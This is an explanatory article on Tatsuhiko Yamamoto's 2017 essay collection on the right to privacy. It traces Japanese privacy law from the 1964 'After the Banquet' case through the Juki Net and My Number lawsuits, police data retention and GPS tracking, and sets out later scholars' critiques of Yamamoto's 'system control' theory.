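# Tatsuhiko Yamamoto's "Thinking about the Right to Privacy" (プライバシーの権利を考える, 2017)

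## Japanese privacy law before the book, 1964 to 2008

*Thinking about the Right to Privacy* (プライバシーの権利を考える) is a collection of essays by Tatsuhiko Yamamoto, a constitutional lawyer at Keio University in Tokyo. Shinzansha published the 294-page book in September 2017. It contributes to a debate about what the right to privacy protects and what it lets a person demand, which Japanese courts and scholars had by then carried on for half a century. The debate began with a 1964 judgment about a novel, took its modern form in a 1970 article by the constitutional scholar Koji Sato, and reached the Supreme Court in 2008 in a set of lawsuits over a national residents' register.

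### A right without a text

The word "privacy" does not appear in the Constitution of Japan. 始澤's *日本におけるプライバシー権と自己情報コントロール権の発展* recounts that, during the drafting, staff at the Allied occupation headquarters listed a right of privacy as desirable but not essential to include. They had in mind physical intrusion by the police, through eavesdropping and constant visits to private homes. The proposal did not reach the final text, so lawyers later had to find another legal basis for the right.

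The right to privacy rests on Article 13 of the Constitution, which protects respect for the individual and the pursuit of happiness. The reasoning is that some interests matter so much to living as an autonomous person that they carry the same constitutional weight as the rights the text names, and that freedom in private life is one of them. The Supreme Court defined this freedom case by case. In 1969 it held that the police may not photograph a person's face or appearance without good reason. In a 1995 case on compulsory fingerprinting, it accepted that a fingerprint reveals nothing about a person's thoughts or character, but reasoned that careless or hostile use could still harm private life because each fingerprint is unique and never changes. In both cases the Court described a freedom not to be photographed or fingerprinted *midari ni*, roughly "without good reason". Murakami (村上)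 points out in *情報プライバシー権の類型化に向けた一考察*, a 2023 article on how to classify privacy rights, that the phrase recurs across Japanese case law.

The phrase goes back to a lower court and a private quarrel. On 28 September 1964 the Tokyo District Court decided a suit over the novel *After the Banquet* (宴のあと). One of its central characters was a politician, and the book described his election campaign and his relations with women. Readers could recognise a real man behind him, and that man sued. The court recognised a legal right not to have one's private life disclosed without good reason. To win, a plaintiff had to show that the disclosed matter

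- was a fact of private life, or something people might take for one;
- was something an ordinary person in the plaintiff's position would not want made public;
- was not yet known to the public.

The words "might take for one" matter when the offending work is fiction. A novelist can always reply that a scene is invented, and if the rule covered only true facts, the plaintiff would have to confirm the embarrassing parts in order to win. The court ruled out that defense. 始澤 draws on a scholar named Sakamoto for another view of the injury, in which the plaintiff suffered less from the exposure of secrets than from readers identifying him with an invented character and remembering him as that character.

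Either way, this was a right against publication that came from tort law, and courts mostly had to weigh it against freedom of expression. It offered little help to someone whose information a government office had collected but not published.

### Sato's right to control one's own information

Computers and the welfare state made that complaint more pressing, since public bodies now gathered details of daily life that had once stayed within the home. Sato's two-part article of 1970 was the first in Japan to present privacy as a right to control one's own information, and this became the prevailing view. Murakami gives the definition in the wording of Sato's later textbook, which describes a person as a morally autonomous being who pursues ends he or she judges to be good and communicates with others while doing so. Privacy, in this definition, is that person's right to decide how far others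 may learn and use information bearing on his or her own existence.

Sato based the right formally on the pursuit of happiness in Article 13, and substantively on people's need for certain living conditions for love, friendship and trust. For example, people tell a friend things they would not tell an employer, and choosing whom to tell is part of what makes the friendship close. In *プライバシー権の再構成*, Otonashi (音無), who would later propose replacing control over one's information with a right to its proper handling, likewise describes the prevailing view as resting on the freedom to form intimate relationships.

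This right is much broader than the 1964 right. It applies when an official collects, stores or passes on information, whether or not anyone publishes it. It also has a positive side, under which people may ask to see what a record holder has on them and to have errors corrected or entries deleted. How much of this positive side follows from Article 13 without a supporting statute remained disputed.

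Sato limited the right by dividing information into two categories, because a right that strong would stop ordinary government if it covered every fact about everyone. Core information (プライバシー固有情報) concerns the basis of moral autonomy. It includes beliefs, basic facts about mind and body, and facts that give rise to serious social discrimination. In principle, the state may not acquire, use or disclose it against the person's will. Peripheral information (プライバシー外延情報) concerns outward life and affects moral autonomy only indirectly. The usual example is an address. The state may collect, hold and use peripheral information for a proper purpose and by proper means without infringing privacy. A privacy problem arises only when someone misuses the information, or accumulates it and uses it in accumulated form.

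Critics found a gap in this last condition. Murakami objects that nobody can tell from the theory what counts as misuse, or how much information an agency must accumulate before it violates the right. The objection is serious because people have almost no say under the theory when each peripheral item enters a file. Saito (斉藤), in *プライバシーにおける「自律」と「信頼」*, even says that the control theory originally left peripheral information outside the right altogether. A person would then have no claim over any single item, yet would acquire one over the whole collection at some unstated point. Sato's own view changed over time. 始澤 quotes him admitting that at first, with telephone directories in general circulation, he had not thought that names, addresses and telephone numbers needed this protection.

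Other critics found the terms "own information" and "control" vague. But the missing threshold for peripheral information was the issue that reached the courts, because the next big dispute concerned a database that contained almost only peripheral information.

### Juki Net in the lower courts

Juki Net (住基ネット) is the network through which Japanese authorities share residents' identifying details. The Diet created it in 1999 by amending the Basic Resident Register Act, and it began operating on 5 August 2002. Each municipality already kept a register of its residents. The network links those registers by dedicated lines to the prefectures and to a central processing body, which answers queries from national agencies. It carries each resident's name, date of birth, sex and address, an 11-digit resident code, and a record of changes to any of these, according to *住基ネット訴訟の論点*, Saeki's (佐伯)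 law review study of the litigation over the network. The government promised that the network would reduce paperwork by letting offices check residents' details without asking for a certificate. By April 2005 the law allowed this for 275 kinds of administrative task.

Some residents feared leaks, and many also feared the code because a single number attached to agencies' separate files on tax, pensions, health and other matters would let an official combine them. The courts called this practice data matching. In the best-known suit, 28 residents of Ishikawa Prefecture asked the Kanazawa District Court to stop the prefecture from passing on their details, order their deletion from the network, and award each resident 110,000 yen. They relied on the right to control one's own information. They also claimed a right to their names, which they said a number would replace, and a freedom from comprehensive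 management by the state.

On 30 May 2005 the court granted every claim except the one for damages. It accepted that names and addresses are not usually very secret, but said this depends on the person. A stalking victim needs to hide an address, and someone living in a different gender from the registered one may need to hide the entry for sex. The court saw the code as a master key that agencies could use to join their files, which would leave residents as if naked before the administration. Even the fear of this, it said, could make people hold back in how they lived. It considered the network's convenience a private benefit, and said each resident could decide whether it was worth the loss of privacy. *Unconvincing catchall net* (2005), a Japan Times editorial on the ruling, stressed that it was narrow, since the court faulted the refusal to let people opt out but did not strike down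 the network.

By December 2006, district courts had dealt with 11 Juki Net cases, and residents had won only that case, according to The Japan Times' *High court overturns previous privacy ruling on Juki Net*. Several of the judgments against residents relied on a distinction much like Sato's. The Nagoya District Court, for example, separated information at the core of privacy, such as beliefs, from "objective, external" matters, and placed all of the Juki Net data in the external group. Sato's theory was designed to extend privacy to databases, but these courts used a similar distinction as a reason to give the data in this one less protection.

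The high courts split within eleven days. On 30 November 2006 the Osaka High Court adopted both the right to control and Sato's two categories by name. It regarded the four basic items as low in secrecy, so it asked only whether the state had a proper purpose and whether the network was a necessary and reasonable way to achieve it. The court accepted the purpose but rejected the means, because it examined the safeguards closely and found them weak. Under the general statute on personal information in administrative agencies, an agency could change the purpose for which it held data and decide for itself whether it had adequate reason to use the data outside that purpose. No independent body supervised these decisions. The court also had the example of the Defense Agency, which disclosed in 2003 that 794 municipalities gave its recruiters information on young people of eligible age, and that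 332 of them had gone beyond the four items open to inspection. The court held that the danger of data matching was therefore concrete, and that applying the network to residents who objected to it violated their privacy.

On 11 December the Kanazawa branch of the Nagoya High Court reversed the Ishikawa residents' victory. Its judgment, *住民基本台帳ネットワーク差止等請求控訴事件* (Courts of Japan, 2006), details the safeguards: statutory limits on who may receive the data, criminal penalties for leaks, encrypted lines, firewalls monitored around the clock, and access cards for operators. It also describes break-in tests that Nagano Prefecture ran in 2003. In the village of Achi, testers inside the municipal office network took over the old register server but could not get through the firewall to the Juki Net server behind it. After unlocking that server's rack and plugging in directly, they got in and could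 read the villagers' records. An attempt to break into another town's system over the internet failed. The court concluded that the residents faced no concrete danger of a leak.

The two courts considered much the same rules. Saeki attributes the difference to trust: the Osaka judges asked whether the rules would work in practice, while the Kanazawa branch assumed that officials would follow them.

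### The Supreme Court's judgment of 6 March 2008

The Supreme Court ruled against the residents in four suits, from Osaka, Ishikawa, Aichi and Chiba (The Japan Times, *Privacy vs Juki Net*, 2008). In the main judgment, the First Petty Bench overturned the Osaka ruling. The Court summarizes this judgment in English in *Judgment concerning the relationship between the act of an administrative organ* (2008), and Saeki reproduces the reasoning.

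The Court began with Article 13 and the familiar formula that everyone has the freedom not to have information about themselves disclosed to third parties or made public without good reason. It did not mention the right to control one's own information in its reasoning, although the Osaka court had affirmed that right and both sides had argued over it for years.

On the data itself, the Court reasoned that people expect to reveal their name, birth date, sex and address to some others in ordinary life, and that municipalities had handled these details long before the network existed. The record of changes to them added little. The Court held that none of this was highly secret information about a person's inner life. It treated the resident code the same way, provided that officials used it only for its intended purpose, and so did not take up the master-key argument that had persuaded two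 lower courts.

The Court could have stopped there, but it went on to examine the system. It asked whether some technical or institutional flaw in Juki Net created a concrete danger that residents' details would reach third parties without a legal basis or outside a proper administrative purpose. It found none, and gave these grounds:

- No defect in the system exposed the data to easy leakage through outside intrusion.
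- Disciplinary measures or criminal penalties awaited recipients who leaked the data or used it for other purposes.
- The law required review bodies for the protection of the data, both in the prefectures and at the central processing body.
- Data matching was itself a forbidden use, and an official who gathered or handed over secret personal records for that purpose committed a crime.
- No institution had the power to manage in one place all the personal information that the various agencies held.

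The Supreme Court also corrected the Osaka court on a point of statutory law. It held that the Basic Resident Register Act is a special law, so its ban on using the data for other purposes prevails over the looser general statute. Because there was no concrete danger, the authorities' handling of the data did not amount to disclosure without good reason, and it did not infringe anyone's freedom under Article 13, even if that person had refused consent. The court's examination of the system, as distinct from the individual items of data in it, is the part of the judgment that matters most for Yamamoto's approach.

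Saeki thought the result understandable, because the courts that ruled for residents had not pointed to a single case in which anyone had used the resident code for data matching. Saeki also found those courts' remedy odd, since a danger built into the network would threaten everyone on it, not only those who had asked to leave. Saeki was less satisfied with the Court's reasoning, because it had passed up an ideal occasion to recognise the right to control and its reading of the statutes was open to doubt. The general law expressly gives way to stricter laws when an agency makes a one-off use of data outside its purpose, but it has no such clause for an agency that formally changes the purpose. Saeki found the Osaka court's interpretation of that omission more convincing.

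The safeguards also drew criticism. The Japan Times complained that the Court had ignored the ordinary risk of a worker accidentally uploading registry data to the internet. Saeki observed that the review bodies could investigate and advise but could not stop anything in advance, and that the law did not require anyone to notify residents when an agency used their details. The Diet could also weaken the ban on other uses at any time by adding to the list of permitted ones.

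## What the book argues about databases, surveillance and big data

Yamamoto's book keeps the right to control one's own information, which the Supreme Court had passed over in 2008, and combines it with an inquiry like the Court's into the design and safeguards of a data system. The essays date from different years. The National Diet Library's catalogue lists the opening essays as "The Right to Privacy", "Privacy", and "Privacy and Personal Information Protection in the Database Society". Another essay, at page 67, is about the Constitution and the collection and storage of information by the police. Ikegame (池亀), who quotes it in *情報技術の高度化と犯罪捜査*, a long study of information technology and criminal investigation, traces it to a 2010 issue of the police journal *警察学論集*. Yamamoto also published a keynote report, "The Right to Privacy", in the law journal *Jurist* in 2010. That report is probably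 the book's first essay, although the catalogue does not give the essays' origins.

### From the item to the system

In Murakami's account of the main argument, Yamamoto starts from the prevailing control theory of privacy (p. 5). He then turns to American scholars who had made what he calls a structural turn, shifting their attention to the structure, or architecture, of databases and information systems (from p. 7). Architecture here includes legal rules as well as software. It covers what a database records, which other databases it can connect to, who can search it, and what stops them from searching it for the wrong reason.

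Yamamoto concludes on page 11 that the right to privacy still rests on control over one's own information, but that in substance it is increasingly becoming "system control", or a demand about structure. A resident cannot decide, each time a clerk opens a file, whether the clerk may see an address, but can demand a system in which clerks need a reason to open files and someone checks that they had one.

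On the same page, Yamamoto gives the right an objective side. A subjective right is one that a particular person can claim for his or her own benefit, while an objective norm binds the state whether or not anyone in particular has a claim. Yamamoto stresses the objective side because a database can affect the whole of society, so its architecture as a whole has to be under control. Murakami reads him as accepting both sides. The objective side bears on the remedy that Saeki found odd in the Juki Net suits, which let only the objectors leave, because letting a few people out does not repair a defect in the architecture.

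On page 11, Yamamoto also extends control to peripheral information, which Sato had left largely to the state, because someone who holds enough peripheral facts can infer core ones from them. Ikegame gives an example from the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove. Buying a book about cancer shows little beyond an interest in the disease, and people buy wigs for many reasons, but together the two purchases suggest a patient in treatment. Neither shop has recorded anything about the customer's health, yet whoever combines their records has learned something that Sato would place in the core.

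Murakami coined the names that scholars now use for this theory, the "structural review" theory and the theory of a "right of system control", although the passage he quotes from the book already contains the phrases "system control" and "structural demand". He considers it a bold change of approach because Yamamoto looks at the system that handles the information, while earlier versions of the control theory dealt only with the information itself.

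### Rights before harm

A theory of this kind has to explain how a system can violate someone's rights before anything bad has happened. Personal details kept in a badly guarded file, for example, may never leak. The constitutional lawyer Go Koyama, whom Ikegame quotes, remarks that it is not self-evident why a constitutional right should count as restricted before any concrete harm has occurred.

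According to Ikegame, Yamamoto suggested an answer in the 2010 *Jurist* report. It comes from American constitutional law, where courts sometimes apply what scholars call prophylactic rules, which guard against violations that a court would have trouble detecting one at a time. The usual example is the Miranda rule of 1966. The US Constitution forbids the state to compel people to incriminate themselves, but a judge can rarely reconstruct what happened in an interrogation room. Courts therefore exclude confessions that police obtain from suspects in custody without first warning them of their rights. Because some of these confessions were voluntary, the rule protects more than the Constitution strictly requires. The American scholar David Strauss defends the excess as a deliberate choice between two kinds of error. He finds the same choice in free speech law, where courts strike down an overbroad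 statute even if the state could lawfully have restricted the challenger's speech.

Applied to databases, the reasoning would be roughly that officials misuse files out of sight, and the person concerned may learn of it years later or not at all, so a court that waited for proof of misuse would miss most of it. The court can instead require safeguards from the start, accepting that it will sometimes condemn a database nobody would have abused. Ikegame agrees that courts may act preventively. But Yamamoto thinks the difficulty of providing a remedy helps to shape the right itself, whereas Ikegame sees the preventive rule only as a means of catching violations of a right that stays the same.

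### Juki Net under Sato's theory and under Yamamoto's

Juki Net is a convenient test, because its data looked so ordinary. The comparison here is an illustration and not Yamamoto's own.

A judge who follows Sato first sorts the six items in the network and finds that all of them are peripheral. The judge then examines the state's purpose and means, and checks for misuse or accumulation. Because there is no known case of data matching, the judge would probably conclude that the state has not infringed anyone's privacy so far.

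A judge who follows Yamamoto has less use for the sorting. This judge first asks which agencies' files carry the resident code, whether an official with access to two of those files could join them, and what the joined files would reveal. Three changes of address in one year mean little in a register, but next to a record of consultations with the police they may show that someone is hiding from a violent partner. The judge then asks whether a statute forbids matching, whether the software also prevents it, whether the supervisor is independent of the people who run the network, and how easily an agency or the Diet could relax the rules later.

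Suppose the Diet gave one agency the power to manage all the files together but left the six items unchanged. Under Sato's classification, an address would stay in the same category, and a resident would have to argue that accumulation had gone too far. Under Yamamoto's theory, the resident could object to the new power itself, before anyone used it. The two views overlap, though, because Sato's later textbook, as Murakami quotes it, also describes a threat to autonomy once bulk accumulation makes wide use *possible*. But Sato gives no way to tell when that point has come, whereas examining the system's design does.

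Asking Yamamoto's questions does not guarantee that residents win, because a judge can ask all of them and still trust the officials. The Osaka High Court and the Supreme Court, for example, reached opposite rulings.

Murakami regards the theory as consistent with the 2008 judgment, since the Court reviewed the system's structure when it looked for defects. That describes the Court's review fairly, but the Court never tied its review to a right of control, as Yamamoto does. The judgment therefore supports his method of structural review better than it supports the right he bases it on.

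### Several reasons for protecting privacy

Sato's reasons for protecting privacy, autonomy and close relationships, work well for a diary or a medical history. They work less well for an address in a government computer, which has little to do with anyone's friendships. If Yamamoto was to bring such data under the right, he needed further reasons, and on page 44 he lists five kinds of value that privacy serves. Murakami gives them as

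- values of personality;
- values concerned with building relationships;
- values that help to constitute a community;
- democratic values;
- anti-totalitarian values.

The last three concern more than the person whose data is at stake. For example, the state might keep a file of who attended which public meeting. Each entry records something done in public, and many attendees would not mind a neighbour knowing. People may still stay away from the next meeting if they know the state keeps this list, and then everyone loses something, including those who never go to meetings. Such reasons fit the objective side of the right because they explain why the design of a database matters to people with no particular secret in it.

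Yamamoto was not alone in this. Otonashi describes a wider movement since the 2010s, in which Japanese constitutional scholars reopened the question of why privacy matters and argued persuasively that it protects several different interests. Saito notices that recent theories defending control over peripheral information tend to rely on reasons specific to restraining public power, which differ in quality from personal autonomy. An argument about totalitarianism, for example, applies readily to a ministry but needs considerable adapting to apply to a shop. In Saito's account, a right built on such reasons is no longer a right of personality that a person can assert against everybody, including private parties.

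### Police files

The 2010 essay on the police applies the same change of focus to criminal investigation. It criticizes what Yamamoto calls "acquisition-time centrism" (取得時中心主義). Information is acquired, stored, and then used and analyzed, but Yamamoto argues that lawyers concentrate on the impact of acquisition and put nearly all their effort into justifying it. For example, there has been much less law on how long the police may keep a lawfully taken fingerprint, or what they may compare it with, than on whether they may take it.

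Ikegame adopts the term and considers it accurate for both Japan and the United States. He applies it to the DNA profiles, fingerprints and photographs that police keep from one investigation in case they help with another. In his view, the first investigation justifies collecting the data but not keeping it for crimes that nobody has yet committed, so he treats storage for later use as in effect a second acquisition that needs its own justification. The authorities would have to base that justification on a forecast of how likely the person is to offend again, how serious the offence would be, and how useful this type of data would be in solving it. He also wants a fixed retention period and a later check on whether the forecast still holds, for example when the person's sentence ends.

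Such rules are structural in Yamamoto's sense, and Ikegame's account of the DNA database shows why their legal form matters. The database ran under a 2005 regulation of the National Public Safety Commission, which oversees the police, and the general statute on personal information held by administrative agencies. One writer on police DNA work doubted that the database needed a further statute. Ikegame replies that if taking the sample is intrusive enough to require a warrant, keeping the profile in a database requires an act of the Diet.

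Ikegame argues that the law should keep its rules on acquisition and add rules on later use. He rejects the reverse of acquisition-time centrism, which would let the police gather data freely but strictly control what they do with it. The American scholar Orin Kerr has proposed something close to this. Ikegame objects partly because collection, analysis and sharing now follow one another so quickly that the law cannot easily separate them. He also cites another American scholar, Christopher Slobogin, who points out that limits on the final stage cannot stop unseen abuse of data the police already hold, and do not remove the feeling of being watched.

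The known parts of the book do not cover predictive policing, the use of data analysis to estimate where crimes will happen or who will commit them. A few months after the book appeared, Yamamoto (2017) discussed prediction in criminal justice in *プロファイリングの法的諸論点*, a paper on the legal problems of profiling. The paper's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that some American judges consult in sentencing. It uses more than 130 items, including work history and relatives' criminal records, to score a defendant's risk of reoffending on a ten-point scale.

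### GPS tracking and the argument about degree

On 15 March 2017, six months before the book came out, the Grand Bench of the Supreme Court ruled on police use of GPS devices to follow suspects. Article 35 of the Constitution protects homes, papers and effects against entry, search and seizure. In the passage Ikegame quotes, the Court held that the article also protects comparable private areas from intrusion. It found that GPS tracking overrides the individual's will and infringes an important interest that the Constitution guarantees. GPS tracking is therefore a "compulsory measure" under the Code of Criminal Procedure, so the police may not use it without a specific statutory basis.

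It is unconfirmed whether the book discusses this judgment. The police essay is seven years older than the ruling, and Yamamoto's known comment on it is one line in the profiling paper of December 2017. There he notes a criticism of the "difference of degree" argument, which holds that new techniques are not essentially different from old ones, and names the Juki Net and GPS judgments in brackets. He does not say whether they are examples of that argument or departures from it. The reasoning in the judgments suggests that he may have meant Juki Net as an example and GPS as a departure. The 2008 Juki Net judgment treats the network largely as an old municipal practice made faster. In the 2017 GPS judgment, the Court required specific legislation for GPS tracking, even though the police had always been able to learn where suspects go by following them.

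Yamamoto identifies five differences between older and newer profiling. He uses them to answer the argument that new techniques differ from old ones only in degree, so that a GPS device, for example, needs no rules beyond those for detectives. Newer profiling uses far more data, and an algorithm makes the assessment where a person once relied on experience and hunches. The result looks scientific and objective, so it is harder to correct. Newer profiling also draws on connections that nobody would expect, such as the one between liking curly fries and intelligence, and people who cannot tell what counts against them may become cautious about everything. Finally, the assessment covers more aspects of a person, in finer detail.

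The first and last of these do look like differences of degree. The third and fourth are stronger because they change the position of the person being assessed. Someone who knows that an employer distrusts job-hoppers can explain a short stay in a job, but nobody can prepare an answer about curly fries. These two points do not apply easily to GPS tracking, however, because a suspect who learned of the device would understand what it had recorded.

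The American cases that Ikegame examines offer a better argument about tracking. In *Maynard* (2010), police had followed a man's car by GPS for 28 days, and a federal appeals court held that tracking someone for that long differs in kind from watching them briefly. One visit to a gynaecologist reveals very little about a woman, but a visit to a baby goods shop a few weeks later changes what the first visit means. When the case reached the US Supreme Court as *Jones*, Justice Antonin Scalia objected at the hearing that zero times a hundred is still zero, so if one day of tracking invades no privacy, a hundred days don't either. His opinion for the Court in 2012 relied on the fact that the device was physically attached to the car. But five of the nine justices, in two separate opinions, were willing to treat long-term tracking as an invasion of privacy in itself.

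Ikegame thinks Scalia's arithmetic leaves out the effect of accumulating information. A list of the places someone goes can show how they live, which is a different sort of information from any entry on the list. It is less clear that the Japanese Court decided on this ground. The criminal lawyer Masahito Inoue, whom Ikegame quotes, reads the judgment as chiefly concerned with places where privacy deserves strong protection. The police cannot know in advance whether the next signal will come from such a place, so tracking that records every movement always risks intruding on one. On that reading, even a short period of tracking is a problem. Ikegame criticises this result because he would let the police track a suspect's location for a limited time before the stricter rules apply. He also thinks the device makes no difference. In his view, detectives who gathered the same locations on foot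 over the same period would intrude just as deeply, and a law that dealt only with GPS would leave them free to do it.

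## How scholars and courts have treated the theory since 2018

Yamamoto's theory combines a personal right with demands about how whole systems are designed, and later scholars have asked whether the two fit together. Murakami's 2023 article ranks it with a theory by Masakazu Doi as the most developed form of the self-information control view, then raises four doubts. Yamamoto had already restated his position in 2019, in the fourth issue of the journal *Kenpo Kenkyu* (憲法研究), and Saito's account of that article shows that it bears on some of the same points.

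### Murakami's doubts and Yamamoto's 2019 article

Murakami thinks Yamamoto is too attached to a single definition. The American scholars Yamamoto draws on tend to divide privacy into several rights, and Yamamoto names five kinds of value that it serves. Murakami argues that if there are different reasons for protecting privacy, there should be different rights. Yamamoto partly addresses this on page 44, where he writes that the emphasis can vary with the context and with who is restricting the right. A judge could therefore protect a diary more strongly than an address, but Yamamoto doesn't specify how much more, and Murakami wants people to be able to predict the result.

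Murakami also finds the terms "own information" and "control" even vaguer in Yamamoto's work than in Sato's, perhaps on purpose. In 2019 Yamamoto wrote that the word "control" misleads people, because constitutional lawyers do not use it to mean complete and exclusive command over information, like an owner's over property. This clears up one misunderstanding but leaves open what a person can demand, so it does not answer Murakami's complaint.

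The sharpest disagreement is over peripheral information, such as addresses. Murakami fears that a right to control all of it would sometimes be too strong. To address the worry that someone will infer core facts from it, he suggests that the law could treat those facts as core once someone has inferred them. In 2019 Yamamoto defended the book's wider control by arguing that profiling can now make such inferences automatically and with high accuracy, exposing facts that the person never chose to reveal. Under Murakami's rule, protection begins only after an agency has inferred, for example, that someone is ill. Yamamoto's rule avoids this delay by applying from the start, but it also covers many harmless uses of an address.

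Japanese courts have begun to notice the danger of inferring new facts from personal data. Kakumoto (角本), in *サイバー時代におけるプライバシーの法理論* (2020), a study of privacy in private law, discusses a leak at a correspondence-education company, where a contractor's employee took customers' details, including children's names, birth dates and addresses, and sold them to list brokers. In October 2017 the Supreme Court held that the law protects such details, and the court that reheard the case mentioned the risk that someone could use AI to infer further facts from them. Kakumoto reads the remark narrowly, as a reason to demand great care from companies. No court had yet held that the inference itself violates privacy.

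Murakami's last doubt concerns who can enforce structural review. The book gives the right both a personal and an objective side, and Saito's account of the 2019 article adds nothing about how they relate. Other scholars favor one side. The constitutional lawyer Joji Shishido, whom Saito discusses, treats peripheral data mainly as a matter of objective law, under which the state needs a statute and securely structured systems whether or not it has infringed anyone's right. Doi prefers a personal right, because the individual is the one who suffers when an agency mishandles data. The choice matters most to a resident who wants to sue before any leak and has to explain what the state owes that resident in particular.

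### Other theories, tested on one case

Suppose a city holds families' addresses from school enrolment. Without asking the families, it passes the addresses to its welfare office, which uses them to choose whose benefit claims to inspect. None of these scholars discusses this case, so the answers here are extrapolated from their general positions.

Yamamoto would ask whether a statute allows the transfer, whether the welfare office can join the addresses to other files, and who checks the office's searches. He would also give the parents some say, since an address falls within their control. But the theory doesn't make clear whether the transfer has to stop for a family that refuses, so the vagueness that Murakami criticizes causes a practical problem here.

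Doi gives a clearer account by dividing control into two kinds. Control as decision means that the state needs a person's consent to acquire, use or disclose information about them. Control as checking means that a person can see the record, have it corrected and have improper use stopped. Doi applies checking to all personal information but decision only to core information. Doi reasons that people cannot avoid having others collect peripheral facts about them in daily life, so a law requiring consent would end up presuming it. The parents therefore could not veto the transfer. They could inspect the record and demand proper handling, though Doi regards the right to check as an abstract right, which the Diet must put into effect by statute. Murakami objects that a theory so concerned with proper handling is no longer really about control.

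Otonashi draws that conclusion openly and replaces control with a right to the proper handling of one's information. In Otonashi's view, consent fails as a foundation because people often cannot judge what they are agreeing to, and asking them burdens both sides. Requiring consent also blocks useful work, and Otonashi mentions problems in disaster relief, medicine and schools when people applied data protection too cautiously. The test is whether the purpose is legitimate or important, and whether the handling is relevant to that purpose and proportionate. A judge would ask how much the inspections matter, whether addresses help to find false claims, and what the families lose.

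The model for this right is Article 31 of the Constitution, which guarantees due process in criminal cases. Criminal courts can exclude evidence because the police searched without a warrant, and Otonashi would likewise let a serious fault at one stage of data handling affect later stages. If the school had obtained the addresses improperly, the parents might be able to stop the welfare office from using them. A judge would have to weigh the fault, and a missing notice or weak security would not always bar later use. Murakami likes the flexibility but doubts that a model from criminal procedure can govern a dispute between a customer and a shop. He also thinks Otonashi leaves it unclear when handling is unusual enough to need consent.

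Masahiro Sogabe reaches a similar position by considering the purpose of consent. According to Saito, Sogabe thinks decisions about one's information seldom go to the heart of personal autonomy in the way that coming out about one's sexual orientation does. Sogabe sees consent as usually a means of preventing improper handling and the resulting harm. He therefore proposes a right to have one's personal data protected, which includes structural review in the form of an individual's claim to adequate safeguards. On this view, the parents could complain that the welfare office lets any employee search the list. They would not need to argue that choosing who knows their address expresses who they are.

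Hiromitsu Takagi, an information engineer, focuses on the decision that follows a transfer of data rather than on the transfer itself. Writing about the purpose of data protection statutes, Takagi rejects privacy rights as their basis. In Takagi's view, the statutes protect people about whom somebody makes a decision, and their central rule is that the data must be relevant to that decision. The important question is then whether living in a certain street is a relevant reason to inspect someone's claim. An office with perfect security and full legal authority could still fail this test, and questions about access and safeguards would not reveal the fault. Takagi's view is therefore a useful supplement to structural review. Murakami takes a similar lesson from it and suggests that control should extend to the relevance, accuracy, completeness and currency of data as well as to their flow.

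Saito focuses on private parties and would have little to say about the city. The theory draws on American work on "information fiduciaries", companies that owe loyalty to their users because the users depend on them and know much less than they do. Saito's main Japanese example is a Supreme Court judgment of September 2003. Waseda University had given the police a list of people who signed up for a lecture by Jiang Zemin, then president of China. The list contained only student numbers, names, addresses and telephone numbers. The Court accepted that this information was not especially secret, but held the university liable for betraying the students' reasonable expectation that it would manage the information properly.

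Yamamoto reads this case as proof that control is needed, because the students chose to tell the university and not the police, and the university overrode their choice. Saito reads it as a breach of trust, which is closer to the Court's words. In 2019 Yamamoto argued against making trust the foundation. He reasoned that if a company's duties come from social norms, they will be weak where norms are immature, as they are for online platforms. If the duties come from a person's choice of whom to trust, trust is only one way of exercising control.

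Saito grants that immature norms are a real problem but denies that control avoids it. Saito argues that because Yamamoto's control is not ownership, a court applying it to a company would still have to ask what the person could reasonably expect. A doctor's duty of confidence also can't be reduced to the patient's choice of doctor, because patients reveal things out of need. These are good replies in disputes between private parties, but they don't apply to the state, and Saito does not claim that they do. Yamamoto also warns in the book against applying norms of civility to relations between the state and the individual, and Saito acknowledges the concern that minorities may fare badly under a rule that follows majority custom.

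Murakami's own solution is to keep three rights of different strength:

- a right of control for core information, which generally requires consent;
- a right to proper handling for peripheral information;
- a right against the publication of private life, for disputes with the media, where free expression weighs heavily on the other side.

Murakami would apply structural review to the first two rights, perhaps less strictly to the second. He bases proper handling on the eight data protection principles that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy states, adopted in 1980. Under these principles, an agency generally doesn't need consent to use data for its stated purpose, but it needs either consent or legal authority to use the data for a different one. The parents in the school case would therefore have a claim to be asked, even though their right is only the middle one, but a statute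 could defeat that claim. Murakami's scheme is the easiest for a judge to apply, but much again depends on whether information is core or peripheral, and he admits that the boundary needs more work.

### The My Number litigation

The courts returned to these questions when residents in several parts of the country sued to challenge My Number, the national identification number. The authorities create it by converting a resident's Juki Net code, and agencies began using it in January 2016 for tax, social security and disaster response. My Number links much more revealing data than Juki Net carried, including income and benefit records, and employers handle the number too.

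In the suit that the Yokohama District Court decided on 26 September 2019, the plaintiffs relied on the right to control their own information. They said this right included a freedom not to have their information connected to a network against their will, because nobody can follow what happens to data once it is connected. The state answered that the right was too unclear to support an injunction, because there was no agreement on what "own information" or "control" meant. Murakami made much the same criticism of Yamamoto's theory four years later.

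The two sides also disagreed about the system's structure. Agencies keep their own files, and when one requests data from another, a central system identifies the person by codes that differ by agency. The data then travel directly between the two agencies. The state called this distributed management. The plaintiffs replied that the data were in practice in one place, because the state itself ran the central system and copies of municipal data were held at two sites that backed each other up. They pointed to Austria, where an independent data protection body managed the equivalent system.

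The court rejected the claims. It read the established freedom from disclosure without good reason as covering leaks during collection, storage and use, but refused to recognise a general right to stay unconnected, because people's need for secrecy varies with the information. It then asked whether the use of the number had a legal basis and a legitimate purpose, and whether any technical or legal defect created a concrete danger of improper disclosure. The second question concerns the system's structure. But the court also reasoned that My Number did not directly restrict privacy, because agencies had already held all the linked data, and it counted the system's new power to join files only as an indirect risk. Yamamoto's book argues against this item-by-item thinking.

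The court's own findings showed that the safeguards were imperfect. Misdirected tax notices and similar errors at 105 municipalities had exposed the data of more than 700 people. One contractor had passed pension data to a foreign firm without the required permission. The supervisory commission had 141 staff in August 2018 and had carried out 27 inspections in the previous fiscal year.

Jitsuhara (實原), a law professor at Fukuoka University, found a deeper weakness in the My Number Act, which lets the cabinet add further cases in which agencies may share data "in the public interest". Penalties and inspections work against illegal disclosure, so they do little if the law permits too much. The resulting order allows data to go to the police and to public security investigators, and in some of these cases the commission has no power to supervise. Jitsuhara wanted courts to review My Number more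 strictly than Juki Net and to ask whether the Diet itself had clearly decided who may use which data. Jitsuhara's article, *マイナンバー制度と「自己情報コントロール権」*, is based on an opinion for the plaintiffs' lawyers and cites Yamamoto's book as evidence that the right to control had gained wider recognition since 2008. The citation is only a footnote, but the argument resembles the book's concern with legal architecture.

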